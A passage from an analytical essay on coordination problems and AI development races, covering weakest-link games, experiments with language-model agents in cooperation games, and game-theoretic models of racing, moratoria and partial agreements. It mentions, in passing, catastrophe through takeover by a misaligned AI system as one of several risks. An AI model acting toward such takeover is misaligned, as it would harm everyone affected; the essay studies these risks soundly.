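Pledges helped most when players knew the threshold and one shortfall would ruin the result. A known threshold gives everyone the same number to pledge, and a player who sees nine others pledge 15 each has a strong reason to contribute 15 too.

Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty did great harm even though the average contribution hardly changed. When the threshold was uncertain, 5 percent of players contributed nothing after the pledge stage. At that rate, a group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one such player. In four of the ten groups, someone gave less than the lowest possible threshold, which made failure certain. Under the summation rule, more generous players could make up for them.

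Poor coordination explains only part of the fall from 90 to 15 percent, because uncertainty also made the task harder. The most common contribution was still 15 tokens, but if all ten players had given that amount, they would have fallen short of the random threshold 45 percent of the time. Narrowing the range to between 14 and 16 tokens raised the success rate with pledges to 46 percent, so even a rough agreement about what is safe can help considerably.

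The results under the summation rule are less settled. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, an uncertain threshold cut the success rate under that rule from 80 to 7 percent. Players in those experiments often broke their pledges, whereas players in the newer experiment mostly kept them.

### Is failure the exception?

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann reviewed this field and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that the famous early failures depended on particular experimental conditions, and that later researchers found many ways to avoid them. Players do better when effort takes little from their earnings, when groups are small and keep the same members, when there are more rounds, and when the steps between effort levels are smaller. They also do better when they can talk or watch what others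 do.

Some of these remedies are very effective. In one experiment, the failures disappeared when players had to pay a fee to take part. Anyone who paid and then made little effort was sure to lose money, so paying showed the others that a player intended to do more. Devetag and Ortmann add that most of the remedies make the experiments more realistic, since colleagues can usually talk, watch each other and work together for years.

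This is a good reason to doubt that the weakest-link rule alone dooms large groups. But the listed remedies don't always work. Weber cites two experiments in which large groups had trouble coordinating even when they could communicate. Longer play doesn't always help either. Gächter and colleagues had eight groups of four strangers play 50 rounds of their harsh game, and all eight were stuck at the lowest effort by round 22.

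Inferring too much from successful organisations is also risky. Firms that fail to coordinate may close or never grow, so the large firms we can observe are not a fair sample of all attempts. Devetag and Ortmann themselves complain that researchers have paid little attention to how well these experiments match the outside world. Even if coordination failure is the exception, it could still happen far too often when nobody can recover from it.

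### Language models in the same games

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that act on people's behalf, and two studies from 2026 tested how such agents play. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran 41 openly available models through six games. Their weakest-link game had ten players and five rounds. Players chose an effort from 0 to 10, and each received twice the lowest effort minus their own. The classic experiments also weighted the lowest effort twice as heavily as the player's own.

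The models did much better than people usually do. In the weakest-link game, 64 percent of results came close to the best outcome for the group, compared with 2.4 percent in a public goods game and 0.5 percent in a game about sharing a limited resource. Larger models tended to cooperate more across the six games. Prompting a model to consider what the other players were thinking helped a little, while prompting it to reason step by step made no difference.

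The researchers also had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. This suggests that the game measures something that matters in practice. But copies of one model are likely to reach the same answer for the same reasons, which gives them an advantage over a group of strangers. Their high scores in the game are therefore weaker evidence about how agents from different companies would play together.

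Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, examined more closely whether agents respond to incentives. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B in almost 4,000 games. Each game lasted ten rounds and had six players, who started with 40 units each. In every round, a player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool, and the group's target was 120 units. If the group fell short, there was a probability p that all players would lose what they had kept.

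An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only when p is above one half. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although contributing could then only cost them money.

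More neutral wording of the game made little difference. When the instructions said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk under these instructions. Several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at a given risk but still contributed about the same amount. No model consistently made the most profitable choice when its partners followed fixed rules, and two models kept contributing after the outcome was certain.

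Fixed habits like these can produce excellent results when everyone in a group has the same one, but they can also leave the group with no margin for error. Six players who each contribute 2 units every round reach the target of 120 exactly. In games with two different models, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made such a group miss it. Groups that had contributed more than necessary reached the target despite the same shortfall. The pool follows the summation rule, but without a surplus, each contribution is as critical as it would be under the weakest-link rule.

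Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents that tended to copy whichever model earned more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least took over and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high. So an agent's good record with copies of itself is a poor guide to how a mixed population will develop. Companies might run models like these five in large numbers, but more capable models may adapt better.

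### Playing once, with everyone

Several of the most successful remedies depend on conditions that a single attempt at a dangerous project may not offer. Excluding a player does not help if that player's failure would still harm the others. Players cannot learn over many rounds if no round follows the first failure, and a manager who has let a group grow too fast cannot start again. An entry fee shows good intentions only among those who choose to pay it, and anyone who stays out can still cause the disaster.

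Slow growth applies only partly to high-stakes technology. A laboratory can add staff gradually and show them how careful the existing team has been. But states that can already cause a disaster are all participants from the start, so they cannot begin as a small group. They can still act in turn, or raise their precautions in small steps that the others can see. Varian's model predicts that participants will reach the best equilibrium when each can observe those who acted earlier, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's results are consistent with this. Effort must be visible for this to work, and the height of a dike is easier to observe than the care a laboratory takes.

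Making effort cheaper also helps in a game that people play only once, but it has to be very cheap to reassure a large group. Cutting the cost in the original game from 10 cents to 2 would lower the confidence a player needs in each of fourteen others from 95 to 85 percent. Reducing the number of people whose effort is essential would do more. With only two others, a player would need to be 71 percent sure of each, even at the original cost.

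Trust between participants can help from the beginning. In both of Gächter and colleagues' studies, each extra point of cohesion was associated with a lowest effort about 0.3 higher in the first round, before anyone had seen a result. But such relationships take time to build, and nobody has shown that organisers can create them when they need them.

The experiment with pledges is the best evidence about cases where there is only one attempt, because the players could not exclude anyone and had no feedback to learn from. It suggests that participants who want the same outcome need a clear standard and a chance to publicly pledge to meet it. When they have both, self-interest is enough to bring nearly everyone up to the standard, so the fourth step of the argument is much weaker than it first appears.

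With a known threshold and pledges, 99 of 100 players each contributed the required 15 tokens. The other player gave fewer, and one of the ten groups failed. Ten groups are too few to show whether the true success rate is closer to 60 percent or 99 percent. If one player in a hundred falls short, a group of ten succeeds about 90 percent of the time, but a group of a hundred usually fails.

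## Races in which the least careful competitor sets the risk

Precautions take time, so a developer racing for a valuable technology is more likely to finish first if it takes fewer of them. Players in the experiment with pledges gained no such advantage over the others by contributing less. The temptation to skip precautions is greatest in a winner-take-all contest, in which the leader takes all or most of the prize. The fourth step of the argument is therefore more likely to hold in these races than elsewhere.

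### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels do not affect the danger, because only the winner finishes.

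A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, so the cost is the size of the cut divided by n. The gain and the cost balance at

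s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When the teams can see everyone's capability, the leader chooses its level of safety with the runner-up in mind. Suppose the leader has safety s and an advantage in capability of Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e measures the enmity between the teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader has lowered its safety to Δ/e. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore lowers its safety to 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

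The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2, which means that capability can vary by twice as much as safety.

| Capabilities the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, more teams mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

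The high figures depend on teams considering losing almost as bad as a disaster. If losing were only a tenth as bad (e = 0.1), and nobody knew anyone's capability, as many as twenty teams would choose complete safety at μ = 2. For a disaster that kills everyone, a low value of e seems more reasonable, at least for rivals who are not at war.

### When every competitor's technology is in use

In that model, a careless competitor that loses does no harm. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every competitor uses its own version of the technology. Competitor i chooses xᵢ, which measures how loosely it restricts its version. A looser version is stronger but more dangerous. If any xᵢ reaches a critical level that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The probability of this is F(x), where x is the loosest choice that anyone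 makes, so safety follows the weakest-link rule.

If there is no catastrophe, the competitors fight for a prize. Competitor i wins with probability

xᵢᵅ / (x₁ᵅ + x₂ᵅ + … + x_Nᵅ),

where N is the number of competitors and α measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. Against one rival, a competitor that is 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time if α is 3, and 95 percent of the time if α is 30.

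A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth πᵢ. The prize is thus a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. Compton recalled thinking, when he first heard that a bomb might ignite the ocean, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Polborn points out that this attitude corresponds to a prize of zero. Competitor i's expected payoff is

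(1 − F(x)) × (chance of winning) × πᵢ − F(x).

All the competitors end up with equally loose restrictions. Any competitor stricter than the loosest one could relax its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger, because the loosest competitor already determines how much danger there is. This holds even for a competitor that cares very little about winning.

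The competitor that values the prize most determines how low the common level can be. Going above that level adds the same risk whoever does it, but the better chance of winning is worth most to this competitor, so if it is content to stay at the common level, the others are too. One reckless participant therefore makes all the others reckless, whereas the reluctant firm in the earlier example of a shared computer system only held the others back.

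Several shared levels of care can be equilibria, and the loosest possible level is always one. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which the competitors would also reach if they moved in turn. So the dangers in this model do not come from distrust alone.

### Two competitors, five and ten

In the worked example, F(x) rises in proportion to x, and the keenest competitor values the prize at 0.1. Suppose there are two competitors, α = 3, and the current risk of catastrophe is p. A competitor that loosens its restrictions by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points, which is worth 0.00075 × (1 − p). It also raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.01p. In a catastrophe it would lose 1.05, which is the loss of 1 plus the forgone even chance at a prize of 0.1. The expected gain and loss are equal when p is 6.7 percent, and at any lower risk the competitor would benefit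 from loosening a little more.

The general condition for the balance is

p/(1 − p) = (N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N).

With five competitors, the same loosening adds only 0.48 percentage points to the chance of winning, and with ten it adds 0.27, because a small improvement is less likely to be enough when there are many others to beat. The downside barely changes, because a catastrophe is equally bad for each competitor no matter how many others it kills. The balance therefore falls to 4.5 percent for five competitors and 2.6 percent for ten.

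Polborn calls this condition necessary for an equilibrium but then takes the risks directly from it. The resulting figures are too low when there are more than two competitors, because the condition only rules out gains from small changes, and a large change may benefit a competitor even when a small one does not. At a risk of 2.6 percent, one of ten competitors could double its x and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 47 percent. The gain is worth about 0.035, more than the 0.026 lost to the extra risk. The table gives the lowest risk at which neither small nor large changes benefit a competitor, next to the figure from the condition.

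| Competitors | α = 3, small changes | α = 3, all changes | α = 30, small changes | α = 30, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Two competitors are still the worst case, but adding more reduces the risk less than the condition suggests. A developer with no competitors would run no risk in this model, since it would have nobody to beat.

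With α = 30, two competitors run a 42 percent risk of catastrophe even though the prize is small, and each has an expected payoff of −0.39. If both had stayed safe, each would have had an even chance at the prize, for an expected payoff of 0.05. Even with α = 3, the race leaves each with an expected payoff of −0.02.

The example is harsher than necessary, though, because its only risk-free version has no strength, so some competitor always gains by taking a little risk. The general model allows a safe version with some strength. Two competitors with α = 3 would both keep to that version if doubling its strength added at least 7 percentage points to the risk. With α = 30, doubling would have to add at least 71 points to keep them there. How well a safe technology can compete is therefore as important as how much people want to win.

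### Why other models find danger in numbers

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

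Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories. In an illustrative version of the model with three laboratories, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. Gan adds that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, would not slow the race in this model, because laboratories would still gain as much from going faster as before.

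The models disagree about how adding competitors affects risk because they make different assumptions about each competitor's share of the danger it creates. In Polborn's 2025 model, a competitor that goes further than the others always faces all the added danger, and more rivals reduce only what it can gain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins. With ten teams instead of two, a team faces the danger from cutting corners a tenth of the time instead of half the time, but cutting corners improves its chance of winning by the same amount. Gan assumes that the total hazard does not depend on the number of laboratories if they all devote the same share to research, so each laboratory in a larger group is responsible for less of the hazard and has less reason to slow down.

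Polborn's result also depends on all versions of the technology having the same critical level, so that ten equally loose versions are no more dangerous than one. If each version had an independent chance of disaster, the formula for at least one failure would apply. The total risk would then be 29 percent for ten competitors at 3.4 percent each, compared with 13 percent for two competitors at 6.7 percent each. Those levels would no longer be equilibria, but the comparison shows that the risk ranking of the two cases can easily reverse.

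AI developers use similar methods and may share the same hidden flaws, but each also makes its own mistakes, so it would be unwise to encourage more competitors in the hope of making a race safer. The 2025 model better supports the conclusion that reducing the field from ten to two might do little to make the race safer if the remaining two still compete fiercely.

### Would a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

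Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors will not slow down even when the possible catastrophe is severe, because a catastrophe that hits everyone gives nobody a reason to let a rival go first.

Two states can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays an investment cost I. The AI is safe with probability q, in which case it is worth V, and the second state gets a share S of that value. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

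- for the leader, (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- for the follower, SqV − (1 − q)D.

The term (1 − q)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, q is 80 percent, D is 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead. If D is 10,000, the losses are 1,930 and 2,000, and leading is still better by 70.

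Tan calls the range of values at which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, a state prefers leading to following once V is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V is above 262.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D rises to 10,000, the upper threshold rises to 2,512.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

A state that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and the rival's at 70 percent, going first appears to reduce the expected loss by a tenth of D. With D at 1,000, that reduction is worth 100, so the state would deploy first even if the AI had no other value. Both states may believe their own AI is safer, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

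All of this assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. If neither deploys, nobody loses anything. In the first example, a state loses 130 by leading, but by waiting it loses 200 only if its rival deploys. Waiting is therefore better if the rival is less than 65 percent likely to deploy. When D is 10,000, waiting is better unless the rival is at least 96.5 percent likely to deploy. A worse catastrophe does deter a state that sees even a small chance that its rival will also wait.

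Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, in which states choose before the race begins. In their model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The three researchers nonetheless expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration.

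Firms may reason like Tan's states. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race once there are enough of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. But the same model predicts that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

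*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race, and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. If so, a state that races because it assumes its rival will accelerate regardless may help cause that acceleration.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert, Dung and colleagues, models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

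In a fairly predictable race between two equally capable states, where the loser gets nothing, each state wins half the time if both make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time. The table gives a state's expected payoff when C is 2.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. The minimum-effort game poses the same kind of problem, since people in it hold back only because they doubt the others. In the model, this problem arises whenever C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, according to its formulas. If C is lower, both states race, and if it is higher, both pause whatever they expect from each other.

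When the outcome of the race is harder to predict, those limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage. A different problem arises when the states are unequal. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With C at 2, the stronger state pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker one races because it would otherwise have little chance of winning.

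When the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, C is 10, and the equal states in this example both pause. Polborn's two competitors ran a risk of at least 6.7 percent for the same prize. The results differ partly because a state in the moratorium model can be completely safe and still win half the time, whereas a completely safe competitor in Polborn's example has no strength.

In the model, a state that "pauses" can still win the race to superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, so pausing resembles slow and perfectly safe development more than a halt. This is a weakness in the case for a moratorium, because a ban that denied both states superintelligence would be harder to sustain.

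Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see C as higher, citing open letters, polls and new government AI safety institutes. In one poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But C measures the catastrophe relative to the prize, and governments may also have come to value the prize more. Roussel and colleagues themselves say the current scope for a moratorium is limited.

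Tan and the moratorium paper therefore disagree less about payoffs than about whether a state can expect its rival to respond to restraint. If it can, a sufficiently costly catastrophe can put restraint in the state's own interest, but even a very costly one may not if the rival will deploy regardless.

Tan suggests changing the payoffs instead. If the follower were sure of half the prize, going first would bring no advantage. In the first numerical example, a guaranteed share of 49 percent would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. Alternatively, the leader could face a private penalty of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, for an unsafe deployment. In the example that is 2,000, or twenty times the value of the prize, and Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum. Smaller penalties would still help with lesser disasters.

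### An experiment with paired companies

How people behave in such races may differ from what would be rational. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online, with each person playing a company, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front received a prize of 100 units, or the two shared it if they were level. Each winner could then lose everything they had earned. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who finished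 behind did not face this risk.

In this experiment, a careless player endangered only themselves, whereas in the models above they would also endanger the other player. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition reduced caution, only what affected people's choices once they were competing.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent condition after seeing behaviour that their original model had not predicted. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in that condition than in the other two. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the test statistics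 and the regression results both show more Unsafe choices at the lower risk.

The payoffs help explain why even a 90 percent maximum risk deterred so few people. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each earns 59 units, including half the prize. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize but takes a 10 percent risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 units. With a 60 percent maximum, the expected amount is only slightly higher, at 103 units.

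The findings about the opponent and about falling behind are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, although this link was weaker.

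The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggested the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

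Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which some players always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, while others copy their opponent's last move. It reproduces the broad pattern, but they designed it after seeing the results. It is most useful for distinguishing copiers who start with Safe from copiers who start with Unsafe, because two copiers who start with the same move will both keep repeating it.

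## Whether partial cooperation is worth having

In most of these races, at least one competitor may stay careless whatever the others agree to. Even if only near-perfect cooperation is enough, that does not mean partial cooperation does little good or causes harm.

Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If nine of them adopt precautions that cut each one's risk to 0.1 percent and the tenth refuses, the total falls to about 3 percent. That is still too high to call safe, at nearly thirty times the 0.1 percent that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk, but the nine have removed more than four fifths of the danger. Their precautions would raise the total risk only if they somehow pushed the tenth laboratory's risk above 17.5 percent, perhaps because the most reckless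 projects moved there.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, as in Polborn's model of a shared breaking point, the same reform would leave the risk at 2 percent, and only the tenth laboratory could lower it.

A single failure can ruin a project even when the weakest-link rule doesn't describe its risk. In the version with independent risks, any one failure still ruins everything for everyone, but each laboratory that improves makes disaster less likely. When the individual risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum, so it roughly follows the summation rule even though the damage is all or nothing.

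An agreement can also be partial in what it covers. *Against racing to AGI* argues that solving alignment removes only one of several independent catastrophic risks from AI, which include takeover by a misaligned system, deliberate misuse of an aligned one, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If there were three such risks of 10 percent each, removing one would lower the total risk from 27 to 19 percent. The gain could be smaller if the risks are linked. For example, developers who learn that takeover is unrealistic might relax and make misuse more likely.

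### Between the average and the minimum

The rule that Charles Jones proposed in place of Kremer's product belongs to a family that runs from the average to the minimum. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, analyse a general version with different weights for different people. With equal weights, the shared result G from n contributions g₁ to gₙ is

G = [(g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)/n]^(1/ρ).

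This is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. The parameter ρ sets how well one contribution can replace another. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As ρ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), and at ρ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. As ρ approaches −∞, G approaches the smallest contribution.

Suppose ten participants all start at 0.1 of the required standard, and some of them rise to 1. The last column shows how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieve if only nine rise.

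| Rule | Five at 1, five at 0.1 | Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | Share of the full gain from nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 1) | 0.55 | 0.91 | 90% |
| Geometric mean (ρ → 0) | 0.32 | 0.79 | 77% |
| Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 47% |
| ρ = −5 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Minimum (ρ → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |

Under the harmonic mean, the tenth participant's agreement adds more than everything the other nine achieve, but the nine still achieve a good deal. At ρ = −5, they achieve almost as little as they would under the weakest-link rule. These results depend heavily on the tenth participant contributing at least a little. If that contribution were 0 instead of 0.1, the average would still be 0.90, but every other rule in the table would give zero.

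Weaker-link goods fall between those that depend on the average contribution and those that depend on the minimum. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe them as goods for which raising the smallest contribution has the greatest effect, raising the second smallest has the next greatest, and so on. In their two-country example, both countries get a benefit of 2 even if only one of them contributes a unit. A second unit from the same country raises each country's benefit to 3, while a unit from the other country raises it to 4.

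The same flexibility that makes partial cooperation worthwhile can also bring back free riding and make full cooperation harder to reach. In a variant where extra units add less, a country gives up 2 for each unit it contributes. In the only stable outcomes in pure strategies, one country contributes a single unit and the other nothing. The contributor gets 1 and the free rider 3, although both would get 4 if each contributed two units.

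### Which rule fits a technology

Arce and Sandler think that few of the world's collective problems are strict weakest-link cases, and that more involve weaker-link goods, such as pest control and protection against computer viruses. To judge a particular case, it helps to imagine that all but one participant meet the standard and ask what the last one can still do.

If one country refuses to limit its greenhouse gases, the other countries' cuts keep most of their benefit. A country that refuses to vaccinate against smallpox prevents eradication, though vaccination elsewhere still saves lives. Whether partial cooperation is worth having therefore also depends on whether people's goal is eradication or fewer deaths.

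The value of partial cooperation also depends on whether a second failure would make things worse. If it would, as when a second city is destroyed, preventing some failures is worthwhile even when others happen. If the first failure already destroys everything, partial cooperation can help only by lowering the chance of that failure. How much it lowers that chance depends on whether the participants' risks are separate or come from a shared flaw.

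The value of partial cooperation also depends on whether an attacker can identify the weakest participant. Suppose ten laboratories hold equally dangerous AI models, and a thief needs only one copy. If the thief knows which laboratory has the weakest security, improving the other nine accomplishes nothing. If the thief must pick one at random and gets only one try, securing nine of the ten stops 90 percent of thefts. Theft of a technology may therefore follow the weakest-link rule while accidents with it follow the at-least-one formula, so an agreement that does almost nothing to prevent theft can still be valuable for preventing accidents.

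### When the careful fall behind

Careful participants might also fall behind careless ones, who would then control more of the technology. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers replying to critics of their work on AI risk, note that a European ban on AI development might have no effect on policy in the United States or China. Countries without a ban could expect faster growth, which would give countries with one a strong reason to abandon it.

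*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model to estimate how much ground a country would lose by pausing. A follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up if the leader halts, because at first it gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent if both pause for twelve months while continuing safety research, and 29 percent if only the leader does.

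On these figures, one country acting alone gets nearly the whole benefit of a one-year agreement. This result depends on the generous assumption that the danger from both programmes ends once either country completes its development. If both programmes run to completion, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent under the generous assumption. The leading country also loses its lead if it pauses alone for more than twelve months.

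The timing of restraint also matters. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk can make the world less safe even while making the leader safer. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up with a system that is very capable but less safe than the leader's.

Partial rules can also do harm without any race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. Each can add safety, and they share the revenue. A simple version of the model shows how regulating only the specialist can backfire. Suppose each firm receives 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, so the product's safety is 1 and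 each firm's profit is 0.75.

A regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can stop adding safety, because the specialist must supply all of it. The developer's earnings rise to 0.9, the specialist's fall to 0.09, and the product is less safe than before. If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and both firms earn 0.84.

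A weak rule can do harm this way, but the developer can cut back only because the specialist's effort replaces its own. Under the weakest-link rule, no one else's effort could replace the developer's. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that partial cooperation is harmful because one participant can ruin the result. It is a reason to check whether the rules let someone shift work onto others.

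### A climb to Armageddon

A more surprising argument holds that safety measures can do harm even when they work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not keep her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They argue that AI safety may have the same structure:

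- A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Some safety work does resemble the chalk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that attempts to make AI safer can also make it more capable and bring dangers closer, and advises researchers to choose work that avoids this. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, give the example of training models on human feedback, which arguably made them reliable enough to be commercially successful.

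One reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment with a very powerful system could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain, because the total risk can stay small if the yearly risk falls quickly enough.

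The argument does not require certainty, however. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. If the early failure would end the danger, a safety measure that prevents it must also prevent the later one more than 99 percent of the time to reduce expected deaths.

Another weakness of the argument is that it judges safety measures only by the first failure. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but AI developers may carry on after a disaster. If they do, and the later failure happens anyway, skipping the safety measure leads to 1,010,000 deaths instead of a million. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case: a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but is plainly right. They reply that with AI, an early disaster might make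 later ones less likely, just as the loss of the village might lead the town to improve its defences.

So the question is whether the safety measure would do more than an early disaster to prevent the later one. In the numerical example, suppose an early disaster would lead to reforms that prevent the later one 30 percent of the time, and the safety measure would prevent it 40 percent of the time. Expected deaths are 710,000 without the measure and 600,000 with it. If the two percentages were reversed, the measure would increase expected deaths.

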